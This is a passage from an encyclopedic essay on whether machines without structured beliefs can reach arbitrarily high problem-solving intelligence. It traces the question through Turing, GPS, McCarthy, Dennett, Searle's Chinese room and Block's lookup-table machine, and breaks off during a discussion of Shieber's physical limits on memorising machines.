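# Whether machines without a structured belief system can reach arbitrarily high problem-solving intelligence

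## The question and its terms

Problem-solving intelligence is a system's ability to reach goals across many different problems, regardless of how the system works inside. A belief is, roughly, the state of taking something to be true. In people the two are hard to separate, since we usually explain someone's success at a task by what they believed and wanted. The question is whether a machine could become arbitrarily good at solving problems without an organised set of beliefs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) briefly allowed in *The Superintelligent Will* that such a machine might be possible.

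The question is disputed because quite different mechanisms can produce the same good answers, so success alone does not reveal how a machine works. However, a machine that copes with a changing world must somehow hold information about the world and revise it, and many people would call that information beliefs. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no theory of belief is universally accepted and that ascribing beliefs to artificial agents is controversial.

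### Intelligence, belief and credence

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning (working out which steps lead to a goal), and work published between 2005 and 2007 turned success across problems into a formal score. Defining intelligence by results leaves the question open, whereas including beliefs in the definition makes the answer "no" automatically. Under a definition by results, a machine's right answers count however it reaches them, even if it memorised them. Only the requirement to solve many different problems limits how much a narrow trick can count.

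The encyclopedia entry *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. This includes religious convictions as well as the belief that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey. The definition leaves open what has to go on in a person, or a machine, for them to have this attitude, and philosophers disagree about the answer.

In the representational sense, a belief is an inner state that stands for a claim about the world and takes part in reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and stores a representation of this fact. Several days later, Kai recalls it during a video about molluscs and mentions it to a daughter, a remark that the stored representation helped to cause. To be a belief, a stored representation must also be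 available for drawing conclusions and choosing means to ends, so a sentence in a file that a program never opens is not one of the program's beliefs.

In the interpretive sense, a system's beliefs are those an observer must ascribe to it to predict its behaviour well, assuming it is rational. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) quote Goldstein and Lederman's definition that a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Daniel Dennett, the best-known philosopher in this tradition, called the method the "intentional stance". If a woman boards up her windows and stocks up on supplies, we can predict what she will do next by supposing she believes a hurricane may be coming. Dennett accepted that, on this view, a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would also have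 beliefs.

Chess also supplies a case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Dennett and Jerry Fodor, where a machine has a belief in one sense but not in another. Programmers give a chess computer many specific strategies, and as a result it nearly always tries to bring its queen out early. No part of the program contains that instruction or anything that quickly implies it. An opponent can still predict the machine's play by supposing that it believes in bringing its queen out early. A defender of the representational view may answer that the machine has an "implicit" belief, but this answer is risky because if a pattern in behaviour is enough for belief, whatever produces it, little remains of the demand for an inner representation.

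Researchers who work on AI systems often take the interpretive side for practical reasons. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adopt it partly because it is more liberal, in that it treats an explicit inner representation as perhaps sufficient for a belief but not necessary. A drawback they point out is that several belief ascriptions may predict a person's behaviour equally well, and there may be no further fact about which is correct. For example, if a man at the office says that he left his keycard at home, he might be said to believe that it is on the bed, in the bedroom, or in a coat pocket.

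A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The standard way to interpret the number is through betting. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open, and should pay at most 75 cents for a ticket worth one dollar if it is open and nothing otherwise. Credence and plain belief can differ. A person with one ticket in a large, fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still treat the matter as open. The same person may simply believe that their son is at school, even though their credence in that is lower. Credences also come in both senses. A program may store the number and calculate with it, or an observer may infer the number from the bets the program accepts.

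### What makes beliefs a system

A structured belief system is a set of separate beliefs that can change one at a time, fit together logically or probabilistically, and jointly guide action. A machine could lack one and still have beliefs of a looser kind, so the claim that intelligence needs no structured belief system is weaker than the claim that it needs no beliefs.

The fullest account of separateness comes from Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. In the everyday picture of the mind, they argue, beliefs are functionally discrete states that have a meaning and help to cause other beliefs and behaviour. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator, although he could not have had that belief without many others about cars, keys and refrigerators. Their second example is stricter.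 Alice wants to send some e-mail and also wants to talk to her research assistant, and she believes that she can do either at her office. Everyday psychology assumes that there is a fact about which of these reasons made her go, so one belief can help to cause an action while another that could have caused it plays no part. Ramsey and colleagues describe this picture without endorsing it. Their thesis is that if neural-network models of a certain kind turn out to be right about human memory, then people have no beliefs of the everyday sort.

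In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set four requirements for a belief-like state in a large language model, a program trained to predict text: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Coherence means that credences, or degrees of belief, should fit together according to the rules of probability and should not change when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. A vision system that gives 0.9 to "this is a cup" and 0.6 to "this is a container" breaks these rules, because every cup is a container. Uniformity means that the form of representation is the same across subjects, and use means that the state helps to determine what the model does. All four requirements come in degrees, and people do not meet the coherence requirement perfectly either.

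In *Semantic Bayesian World Models*, Soru (2026) conjectures that language models cannot scale to superhuman intelligence while they store knowledge as statistical associations between strings of text, because nobody can then isolate a belief and update it alone. The paper proposes a system that combines separate credences from separate sources. In one example, a security camera detects a person carrying a box at a garden gate at 22:04, and the system estimates whether this is a courier or a burglar from the police's local burglary rate, the carrier's usual delivery hours, and the household's record of a pending order. If the household cancels the order, only that input changes, and the estimate of theft changes with it, without retraining. The paper supports the conjecture with worked examples but no experiments. According to Soru, a pure language model would refute the conjecture if its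 credences stayed coherent under paraphrase and translation and the model combined evidence across all the cases that a general statement covers.

The phrase "one at a time" should allow for beliefs stored in something like a map. Several philosophers think that the representations behind human belief resemble maps more than lists of sentences. Moving a mountain northward on a map also changes, at the same time, its distance from the coast and the direction of the hike from the mountain to the oasis. In a list of sentences, each of those consequences takes a separate inference. A map should still count as structured, because someone can change one element, such as the mountain's position, without rebuilding the rest, and the consequences then follow, automatically or by inference.

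### Two agents on a grid

An agent on a grid four cells wide and three cells high starts in A1 and has to reach a goal in D1. A wall fills C1 and blocks the straight route.

The first agent, the planner, holds a map of the grid. It writes 0 on the goal, 1 on each open cell next to the goal, 2 on each open cell next to those, and so on outward. The start cell gets a 5. The planner then walks from each cell to a neighbour with a lower number until it arrives. The second agent holds no map, only this table of moves:

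| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | right | right | right | down |
| **2** | right | right | right | down |
| **1** | right (start) | up | wall | goal |

Both agents arrive in five moves, and an observer who saw only these runs would have no ground for rating one above the other.

If the wall moves from C1 to C2, the planner, once it detects the change, corrects two cells of its map, renumbers the cells and walks along the bottom row in three moves. The other agent goes right, up, then right into the new wall, and repeats that last move for as long as it runs. The planner would also fail if its map were out of date. If instead the wall stays in C1 and the goal moves to D3, the planner again finds a five-move route, while the other agent walks to D1 and stops in an empty cell.

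Each agent has a policy, a rule that determines its next action from what it has observed and from its goal, if it is given one. The second agent's policy is the table. The planner's policy is the result of a calculation and takes the goal as an input. Policies need not concern movement. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, a program answers questions about the weather, and its policy determines which answer it gives to each combination of report and question.

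The planner also has a world model, which is information from which one can predict how the environment will change after each action. Its map and the rules of movement imply that "up" in B1 leads to B2 and that "right" in B1 leads nowhere. The entry "up" in the other agent's table contains no such prediction. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines a world model broadly, as any approximation of the environment's transition function, the rule that gives the next state for each state and action. This definition concerns information, so a world model need not look like a map.

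Suppose the second agent learned its table by trial and error, strengthening a move whenever it led toward the goal. The agent is then model-free, meaning it learned actions, or their values, directly, without being given a world model or explicitly building one. After the wall shifts, it must try moves until new experience overwrites the old entries. The planner doesn't need this retraining. The term "model-free" describes how an agent learns and leaves open whether a very capable model-free agent ends up with the information of a world model anyway.

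The planner's mark for "wall in C1" stands for a claim about the world and is used in its calculation, so it is a belief in the representational sense, though a very simple one. The marks even form a small structured system, since each can change alone, and together they describe one possible grid and determine the route. Nothing in the table stands for such a claim, so the table-holder has no beliefs in this sense. Yet as long as the grid stays fixed, we can predict the table-holder's every move by supposing that it wants to reach D1 and believes there is a wall in C1. It therefore has that belief in the interpretive sense, at least until it starts walking into the new wall, when we can no longer assume that it acts rationally.

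The same machine can therefore solve problems without beliefs in one sense of "belief" but not in another, so an answer needs to specify the sense. The more problems a machine solves, the better an observer can predict its behavior by assuming that it is rational and well informed, so high intelligence nearly guarantees beliefs in the interpretive sense. Whether it requires beliefs in the representational sense, or a structured system of them, is much more open to dispute.

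### Three readings of "arbitrarily high"

A kind of machine can reach arbitrarily high intelligence if, for every level of performance below the best possible, some machine of that kind exceeds it. A different machine may do so at each level. But "can" has at least three meanings here.

On the weakest reading, such a machine is logically possible if it has unlimited memory. The table-holder failed because its table covered only one layout. A table covering every combination of positions for the goal, the wall and the agent on the small grid needs 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 entries. An agent using that table would adapt to every change as well as the planner does, without a map. The same method works in principle for a grid of any size.

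A stronger reading requires that the machine could physically exist. The recipe fails this requirement even for small grids. A grid of ten by ten cells with 20 walls has more than 10²⁰ possible arrangements of the walls alone. For thirty by thirty cells, half of them walls, the number exceeds 10²⁶⁹, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. For the larger grid, the planner needs 900 cells of memory for its map and a search that numbers each cell at most once. A physically possible alternative would also have to be compact, and the question is then whether anything so compact could perform as well without containing something that deserves to be called a belief.

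The most demanding reading is that training could produce the machine. A learner that fills in a table has entries only for the layouts it has encountered. To handle a new layout, it must carry something over from the old ones, and the dispute is then about what it carries over.

Whatever training can produce can exist, and whatever can exist is logically possible, but the reverse does not follow in either case. Bostrom and Soru, the two authors who seem most opposed, could therefore both be right. Bostrom made his remark while defending a thesis about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and a footnote there distinguishes what is logically possible from what would be easy to build in practice. Soru predicts what language models will fail to become as developers scale them up.

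## 1950–1980: problem-solving programs and the first claims of machine belief

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machines by what they do. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typewritten messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes.

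This "imitation game" rewards resemblance to a person rather than problem-solving ability. One of Turing's sample questions asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The answer comes after about thirty seconds and is wrong by 100, whereas an immediate correct answer would reveal that the player was a machine.

Turing himself raised the objection that a machine might think, but so differently from a person that it would lose the game. He called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble us if someone can nevertheless build a machine that plays well. On this reply, winning shows something about a machine, but a machine that loses may still be thinking in its own way. Turing also wanted to admit machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked. He therefore left room for a capable machine with an unfamiliar kind of mind, but he did not say what such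 a mind might lack.

### Search in the General Problem Solver

By the end of the 1950s, people could inspect how some programs worked. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon first developed the General Problem Solver, or GPS, in 1957. It treats a problem as a search through states. A state is a situation, such as a formula or a position in a puzzle, and an operator is a step that turns one state into another. The program compares the current state with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks in a "table of connections" for operators that may reduce that type of difference. If the chosen operator can't be applied to the current state, GPS sets a subgoal of changing the state so that it can.

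*A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) uses a small logic problem as an example. The program has to turn "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R", where the letters stand for any statements.

| Current expression | Difference from the goal | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| R and (if not P, then Q) | R is on the wrong side | swap the two sides of "and" |
| (if not P, then Q) and R | "if–then" where the goal has "or" | turn "if A, then B" into "not A, or B" |
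| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | swap the two sides of "or" |
| (Q or P) and R | none | |

In the second row, "not A" becomes "not not P", which is P. The trace printed in *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* is slightly less direct than the table. The program first evaluates a different operator for the "if–then" part, but drops it because using it would mean removing another difference no easier than the first.

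The best candidates for beliefs in GPS are the entries in its table of connections. An entry that pairs "wrong connective" with the if–then rule works like the belief that this rule can change connectives. A programmer can change that entry without changing the others, and it helps determine what the program does next. The program also lists which expressions it has derived from which, in effect recording that one formula follows from another. These entries and lists come close to beliefs in the representational sense, although they concern formulas rather than the program's surroundings, and a programmer supplied the table in advance.

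Newell put such particulars in a separate part of the program for each kind of task. The core, about 4,700 words of computer memory, deals only with abstract "objects" and "operators". The part for logic takes another 2,100 words, and the part for the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle, about ferrying people across a river, takes 900. When the program changes tasks, a routine erases the old particulars and loads the new ones. GPS is general because its core contains nothing specific to any task, but the core cannot solve a problem until someone supplies the particulars.

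In principle, GPS could have worked without the table by trying every operator at every step. If ten operators were available each time, a ten-step solution would be among 10¹⁰ possible sequences. The University of Texas at Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)* explains that the table gives the search a direction. The belief-like part of GPS therefore did more to shorten the search than to make solutions possible, and the planner differed from the giant table of moves on the grid in the same way.

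### McCarthy's thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", discussed at length whether to call such states beliefs. He argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it. He thought ascribing beliefs was most straightforward for machines we understand completely and most useful for those we understand badly. He doubted that it was ever logically required, even for people.

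Someone with a complete listing of a program could in principle predict everything it does by simulating it, without mentioning beliefs. McCarthy replied that the simulation may be a billion times too slow, and that an observer usually cannot see the program's state at a given moment. Describing a program in terms of beliefs also helps people repair it. If a shared computer refuses to run someone's program, an engineer might guess that it "believes" the user has exhausted a quota, and can test this guess with little knowledge of the code.

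The thermostat was McCarthy's simplest case, chosen partly to provoke. It turns the heat off when the room is a degree too warm, turns it on when the room is a degree too cold, and otherwise leaves it as it is. McCarthy ascribed to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed to it no beliefs about the weather, whether the heat is on, or its own beliefs. He conceded that nobody needs this vocabulary to understand a thermostat, but he found it natural when the heating in his own house went wrong. He considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold or the furnace thermostat had a false belief about the water. In fact, a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water but could not, because a valve was stuck.

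He then wrote more generally that having beliefs seems to be characteristic of "most machines capable of problem solving performance". Few machines had beliefs about beliefs, but he expected programs to need them to reason about what they did not know and where to find it. He considered love and hate unnecessary for intelligent behaviour.

The generalisation makes the notion of belief very thin. McCarthy wanted to say that a thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace, because saying so may help with the repair. The thermostat's state no longer guides any action, so it would fail the usual tests for belief in the representational sense. By McCarthy's standard, the table-holder on the grid would also have beliefs, at least the belief that it is in a particular cell. Nearly every machine that solves problems has beliefs by this standard,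 but it does not follow that any of them needs a structured system of beliefs.

### Two ways to define belief

McCarthy offered two methods for making "belief" more exact, so that it would not mean whatever an observer found convenient. One is to define a concept relative to an approximate theory. He argued that some concepts have a definite meaning only within a simplified theory and lose it in a full physical description. In his example, two ski instructors disagree about why a pupil fell. One says the pupil should have bent his knees, and the other says he should have put his weight on the downhill ski. Watching a film settles the matter for both, because they share a theory of skiing in which one factor can change while the rest stay fixed.

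In McCarthy's notation, suppose a theory contains the equation u = f(x, y, z), with f(1, 1, 1) = 3 and f(2, 1, 1) = 5. If x, y and z are all 1, then "u is 3, but if x were 2, u would be 5" is true in the theory. It may be false in the world, since changing x might also change y. McCarthy used this kind of counterfactual to define a free action as one the machine would not have performed if it had believed "I shouldn't do X now" instead of "I should do X now". This definition makes sense only if the theory allows one belief to change while the others stay the same.

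Ramsey and colleagues found this same separateness in the everyday picture of the mind, but McCarthy required it only of the theory that describes the machine. The machine itself might have no part that anyone could alter to change just one belief. McCarthy's definition therefore allowed an observer to describe a machine as having separate beliefs even when its internal workings were thoroughly entangled.

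McCarthy's other method, second-order structural definition, starts from the machine's internal states. For one known machine, we can write a rule B(s, p), which is true if the machine believes sentence p when it is in state s. The thermostat's rule has three entries. He thought it impossible to write one such rule for all machines. Instead he proposed a general standard, β(W, M, B), for judging whether B is a good account of what machine M believes in world W.

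A good rule should ascribe beliefs that include the obvious consequences of other beliefs, are mostly consistent, and change sensibly in response to observation and inference. The machine should tend to do what it believes will achieve its goals, and it should believe what it asserts unless it has reason to lie. The rule should ascribe no more beliefs than it needs, so a stone, which does nothing, gets none. A machine believes p if every reasonably good rule ascribes that belief to it. The sentences that express the beliefs belong to the observer's language, and the machine need not contain them in any form, so McCarthy could speak of the beliefs of dogs and corporations.

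McCarthy admitted that these criteria were vague, but he did not expect radically different rules to meet them equally well. He compared the problem to breaking a cipher, where two different solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short. His expectation is plausible for a machine with a long and varied record of behaviour, but a thermostat has only three states, which makes it more like a very short message. Its states could be about the metal strip inside it just as well as about the room, and an observer could not tell which from its behaviour.

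### Martians and robots in a simpler world

McCarthy went further in a short note in the 1979 paper, claiming that the problems people face largely determine the structure of the human intellect, so a Martian or a machine will need similar structures to solve similar problems. He thought human motives, by contrast, have many accidental features that Martians might lack and that programmers would have no reason to copy. He added that this was not the place to argue for the view.

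John McCarthy used the Game of Life to argue that a robot would have to ascribe beliefs and goals to other robots to succeed, even if it knew the exact laws of its world. In the game, invented by the mathematician John Conway, each square of an endless grid is either on or off, and its next state depends only on its present state and those of its eight neighbours. Patterns in the grid can act as computers and copy themselves. McCarthy imagined such patterns as robots that compete and cooperate, and that know both the laws of their world and its starting position. They still could not calculate the future, because their simulations would run slower than the world itself. No cleverer method could work for every pattern either, since a robot could use it to predict its own next action and then do something else. McCarthy concluded that a robot would instead have to predict that the others will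 do what they think will achieve their goals.

He said he had no idea how to prove this. The example makes a good case that a robot among other robots needs shortcuts, but a robot might predict its neighbours from statistics of their past behaviour without representing what they believe. The example also covers only problems that involve other agents, and the logic problem that GPS solved has none. McCarthy himself noted that we cannot work out the brain's structure just from its ability to solve certain problems. The Martian note may still be right about broad kinds of structure, but we could not tell from success alone which kind a given machine has.

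Elsewhere in the paper, in an entry on free will, McCarthy discussed what a machine would need before anyone could praise or blame it. His answer included beliefs about whether an action would harm someone and about the welfare of others. He wrote that this belief structure may not be needed for "arbitrarily high intelligence in the sense of problem-solving ability". He meant that a machine could be extremely good at solving problems without being a fit subject for moral judgement, though out of context the remark looks like an early claim that a machine could be brilliant without beliefs. Taken together with the Life robots, his position is fairly definite. A very capable machine would need beliefs about the world and about what others believe and want, but it might need none about their welfare.

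### Dennett's stances

Dennett had published similar views in 1971, as McCarthy acknowledged. These views rest on a distinction between three ways of predicting what a system will do. *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (McCarthy, 1983) explains them with everyday machines. In the physical stance, we work from a system's parts and how they interact. In the design stance, we work from its purpose. We can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or circuits, but we need the physical stance to repair it. In the intentional stance, we describe the system as knowing things, as when we say that a cash machine won't pay out because it "knows" the account is empty.

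It is hard to play against a chess machine without taking the intentional stance, which means treating the machine as if it had beliefs and goals. According to a textbook account on the Poplog website, someone who reasoned only from the machine's design, let alone its circuits, would struggle to play a good game. The account adds that we may need this stance because of our own aim of predicting the machine, and that the need does not oblige us to credit the machine with literal beliefs.

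Dennett described a chess program that "believes" in bringing its queen out early, although no line of its code states that preference. McCarthy ascribed beliefs more sparingly. He thought that the chess programs of the time had beliefs almost exclusively about particular positions, and he blamed many of their weaknesses on the lack of general ones. No program could represent the thought that White might exploit Black's weak pawn by putting pressure on it. He also distinguished believing the laws of logic from merely using them. By that standard, GPS used its if–then rule without believing it, since it could not reason about whether the rule was valid.

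McCarthy's own criteria do not settle the queen case, because ascribing the preference explains more of the program's behaviour, which they favour, but also adds a belief, which they count against it. Researchers who now ascribe beliefs to language models from their behaviour must also choose between explaining more behaviour and ascribing fewer beliefs.

### Searle's objection

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle rejected what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands and believes things. One of his targets was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. Given a story in which a customer's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out without paying, such a program could answer that he did not eat it, although that detail is not in the story.

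Searle imagined himself locked in a room, following such a program by hand. He receives Chinese characters and an English rule book that tells him which characters to send back. The rules are so good that people outside mistake his answers for a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Since he does everything a computer running the program would do, Searle concluded that no program is enough by itself for understanding, or for any state that is about something in the world.

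People at Berkeley replied to Searle that the man in the room is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The entire system would then be inside him, and he would still not know that the story was about hamburgers. People at Yale suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle replied that the camera would only send the man more symbols he could not read. Others proposed simulating a Chinese speaker's brain neuron by neuron. Searle imagined the man running this simulation by turning valves on water pipes that stood in for the neurons, and argued that he would still not understand Chinese.

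In his answer to the systems reply from Berkeley, Searle argued that if the right inputs, outputs and program are enough for a mind, then his stomach might have one too, because at some level of description it also processes information. He quoted McCarthy's sentence about thermostats having beliefs as an example of where this reasoning leads. Searle held that a real belief has content that can be true or false, and that it can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious. He did not think the "hunk of metal on the wall" was a candidate for such beliefs. For Searle, the study of the mind begins from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so any theory that implies otherwise is false. If McCarthy were right, he argued, mind would be everywhere, and a science of the mind could not explain what distinguishes minds from other things.

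Searle said openly that he asserted this starting point without argument, and on its own it will not persuade anyone who accepts McCarthy's definition. His list of features is more persuasive because it shows how much of what we ordinarily mean by "belief" the thermostat lacks, although McCarthy had claimed only three beliefs for it and no inner life. In *Can Computers Think*, Searle later recalled asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy's answer, which Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints, listed the same three as his 1979 paper, with "just right" in place of "OK".

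In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) denied ascribing beliefs to telephones and light switches. He argued that ascribing belief is useful only when it is the best way to express what someone knows about a system. For example, a child can understand that a candle held under a thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. He compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1, which belong in the number system even though nobody would need the system for them alone.

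This answers the charge that mind is everywhere, but not Searle's further complaint that the difference between minds and other things must lie in the things themselves, not in how an observer sees them. If the thermostat's beliefs depend on what "someone" knows, an engineer and a child may give different answers about the same device. McCarthy (1986) later insisted that nobody can assign meanings to a running program arbitrarily, and appealed again to ciphers, where about twenty letters are enough to determine a simple solution. This defence works well for complicated machines but, for the reason already given, poorly for thermostats.

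McCarthy agreed with Searle that the man in the Chinese room does not understand Chinese. But he thought the process the man carries out would understand Chinese if it met certain other conditions. He compared the man and the process to Mr. Hyde and Dr. Jekyll, who share one body. The disagreement is partly about what the word "system" refers to, and the thought experiment cannot resolve it because Searle and McCarthy accept the same description of what happens in the room.

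If Searle is right, a machine could answer as well as a person and have no beliefs. He accepted this consequence, writing that a system can have human capacities in some area without any state that is about anything, and gave his desk adding machine as an everyday example. McCarthy, who defended machine belief, linked problem solving to belief, and Searle, its best-known opponent, rejected that link.

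But the room does not show that such a machine could do without structure. Schank's programs could answer questions about the burned hamburger because they stored a representation of what usually happens in restaurants, and Searle's rule book would need to hold the same information in some form. Searle denied that the information means anything to the man or the machine, but not that it is there. His argument therefore concerns whether such stored information counts as belief. It leaves open whether a machine could answer equally well without it, as the philosopher Ned Block proposed in 1981 with a machine that only looks up its replies in a list.

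## 1981–1991: the lookup table and robots without models

Block meant his machine as a counterexample to a behaviourist view that a system is intelligent if it can behave in the right ways, whatever happens inside it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) defended the opposing view, which he called psychologism. It holds that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation, yet one could be intelligent and the other not, because they process information differently.

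### A machine that looks up its replies

Block improved the behaviourist view before attacking it. Turing's test depends on human judges, who may reject an intelligent machine for its odd style or accept a stupid one. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist in two hundred lines of code, mostly by reacting to key words such as "father", yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore removed the judge and defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He chose the word "capacity" because a person who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid still has this capacity, even though they don't use it.

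His counterexample starts from the fact that only a finite, though huge, number of strings of sentences can be typed in an hour. In some of these strings, every second sentence is a sensible reply to what came before. A very large, well-funded team could, in principle, list all such conversations. To make the replies convincing, the team might imagine how a particular person would answer. Block suggested his Aunt Bertha, sitting at a teletype and answering her nephew's silly questions.

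The machine stores this list and only searches it. If the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds every string that begins with A, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence. It continues like this until the hour is up. For a longer test, the team would write a longer list.

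This machine can reply sensibly to anything, so it satisfies the improved definition. But Block judged that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and concluded that behaviour alone does not make a system intelligent. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that exact conversation. Block compared the machine to a man, Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by repeating each one's moves against the other. We stop thinking Jones is a genius when we learn his method, without changing what we mean by "genius".

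Block argued that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, not merely display its programmers', just as people have their own intelligence although their parents produced them. In his view, the lookup-table machine is stupid because its processing is elementary, and it would be just as stupid if the same list had come about by cosmic accident instead of copying.

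Block extended the argument from conversation to action. Suppose a Martian's eyes deliver pictures made of black and white dots, like those in a newspaper. At a given resolution there are finitely many such pictures, and so finitely many sequences of them in a given period. Programmers could in principle store a response to each sequence, and a robot with that list would act as intelligently as a person in every situation. The full table for the small grid, with its 1,320 entries, is a very simple machine of the same type.

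In the representational sense, Block's machine has no beliefs about the world. It uses a stored sentence about the weather only as a string of letters to compare with other strings. In the interpretive sense it has many beliefs, since the best way to predict its replies is to ask what Aunt Bertha believes. But nobody could change those beliefs one at a time. If Aunt Bertha moved house, the team would have to rewrite every conversation that her address affects. If such a machine is possible, it is therefore a clear case of successful behaviour without a structured belief system.

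### Intelligence by definition, and the Martians

Block also found it plausible that intelligence is a second-order property, meaning a property of having other mental properties. On this account, being intelligent means having beliefs, desires and similar states that change in suitable ways in response to one another and to the senses. A machine without beliefs would then be unintelligent by definition.

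Block used "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, not in the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another, so this definition concerns a different notion from problem-solving intelligence. He noted that computer scientists who accepted the behavioural view wanted to build machines that could reason and solve problems, not machines that believe or desire. If a machine without beliefs designed a better engine than any person could, the machine would not count as intelligent under Block's second-order definition, but the engine would be just as good.

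Block used another story about Martians to answer the charge that psychologism is chauvinistic in favouring minds like ours. The Martians behave just as we do, write for our journals and make films that we enjoy, but psychologists from both planets discover that the two species process information differently. Block described the difference as a series of engineering choices. One designer might store information in English and write rules for drawing conclusions from English sentences. Another might first translate each sentence into a logical language, which makes the rules simpler but adds the work of translation. Block thought it would be crude chauvinism to deny that the Martians were intelligent because of such differences.

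Block's view avoids chauvinism because it excludes only some ways of producing behaviour and does not require any particular one. He imagined a critic replying that a machine unlike us might have "shmintelligence" instead, and asking why intelligence should be any better. Block answered that he objected to the table machine because it lacks a "richness" of processing, not merely because it differs from us. This richness perhaps has something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. He admitted that he could not say exactly what it was, but he did not think he had to, because we can reject a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive without having a better one.

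The reply is convincing about the lookup table. We learn less from it about a compact machine that processes information richly but has no beliefs, because Block never described one. Both designs in his example store statements and draw conclusions from them, so his Martians still have beliefs, though perhaps in an unfamiliar format.

Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agreed with Block that the table machine lacks intelligence, but argued that the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not in its inner processes. He concluded that Block's example supports a version of behaviourism, and cited Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside. Block had already conceded that the machine has no information about events after the programmers finish the list, and that it cannot continue beyond a fixed length. He replied that an intelligent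 Robinson Crusoe would not know the news either, and that people eventually die.

If Ben-Yami is right, the lookup table example no longer shows that intelligence depends on inner processes, but it may still show that a machine can solve problems without beliefs. If the machine replies poorly to a problem, the programmers can add better replies, as long as the problem has a limited length and the machine receives the information needed to solve it. No single list covers problems of every length, but for any given level of performance there may be a list that reaches it.

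### How large the table would be

Suppose the two sides exchange 1,000 words in all, from a vocabulary of 10,000. Each word multiplies the number of possible strings by 10,000. Twenty words allow 10⁸⁰ strings, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe, and the full 1,000 words allow (10⁴)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰⁰.

Most of those strings are gibberish, and Block's own figure counts only the sensible ones. He took the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. The true requirement may be higher, because an interrogator can type nonsense and the machine must then have a sensible reply.

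Block described a smaller version that stores the conversations as a branching tree, with a single reply to each remark. Only the interrogator's words then multiply the possibilities, so if they make up half of the 1,000 words, the tree has 10²⁰⁰⁰ final branches. He suggested limiting the test to Basic English, a simplified language of 850 words, which reduces the number to about 10¹⁴⁶⁵. He also pointed out that real people get bored and misread questions, so a smaller tree combined with ELIZA's tricks might pass for an ordinary person. Allowing for such lapses does not help a machine that has to solve arbitrarily hard problems.

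Block's main answer was that his argument needs only a logically possible machine, because the behaviourist definition is meant as an account of what intelligence is, and one conceivable exception refutes it. He added that the machine might be physically possible in a part of the universe where matter was infinitely divisible, and imagined electron-sized creatures recording the conversations.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, rejected even a modest version of this physical claim. He used the laws of physics to calculate how much information space can hold and how much can travel through it in a given time. He concluded that a memorising machine could pass a test of no more than a few seconds. Faster hardware would not help much, because a machine can use only the memory that a signal can reach before the answer is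 due. Doubling the available time makes the volume within reach eight times larger, but doubling the length of the conversation squares the number of strings.

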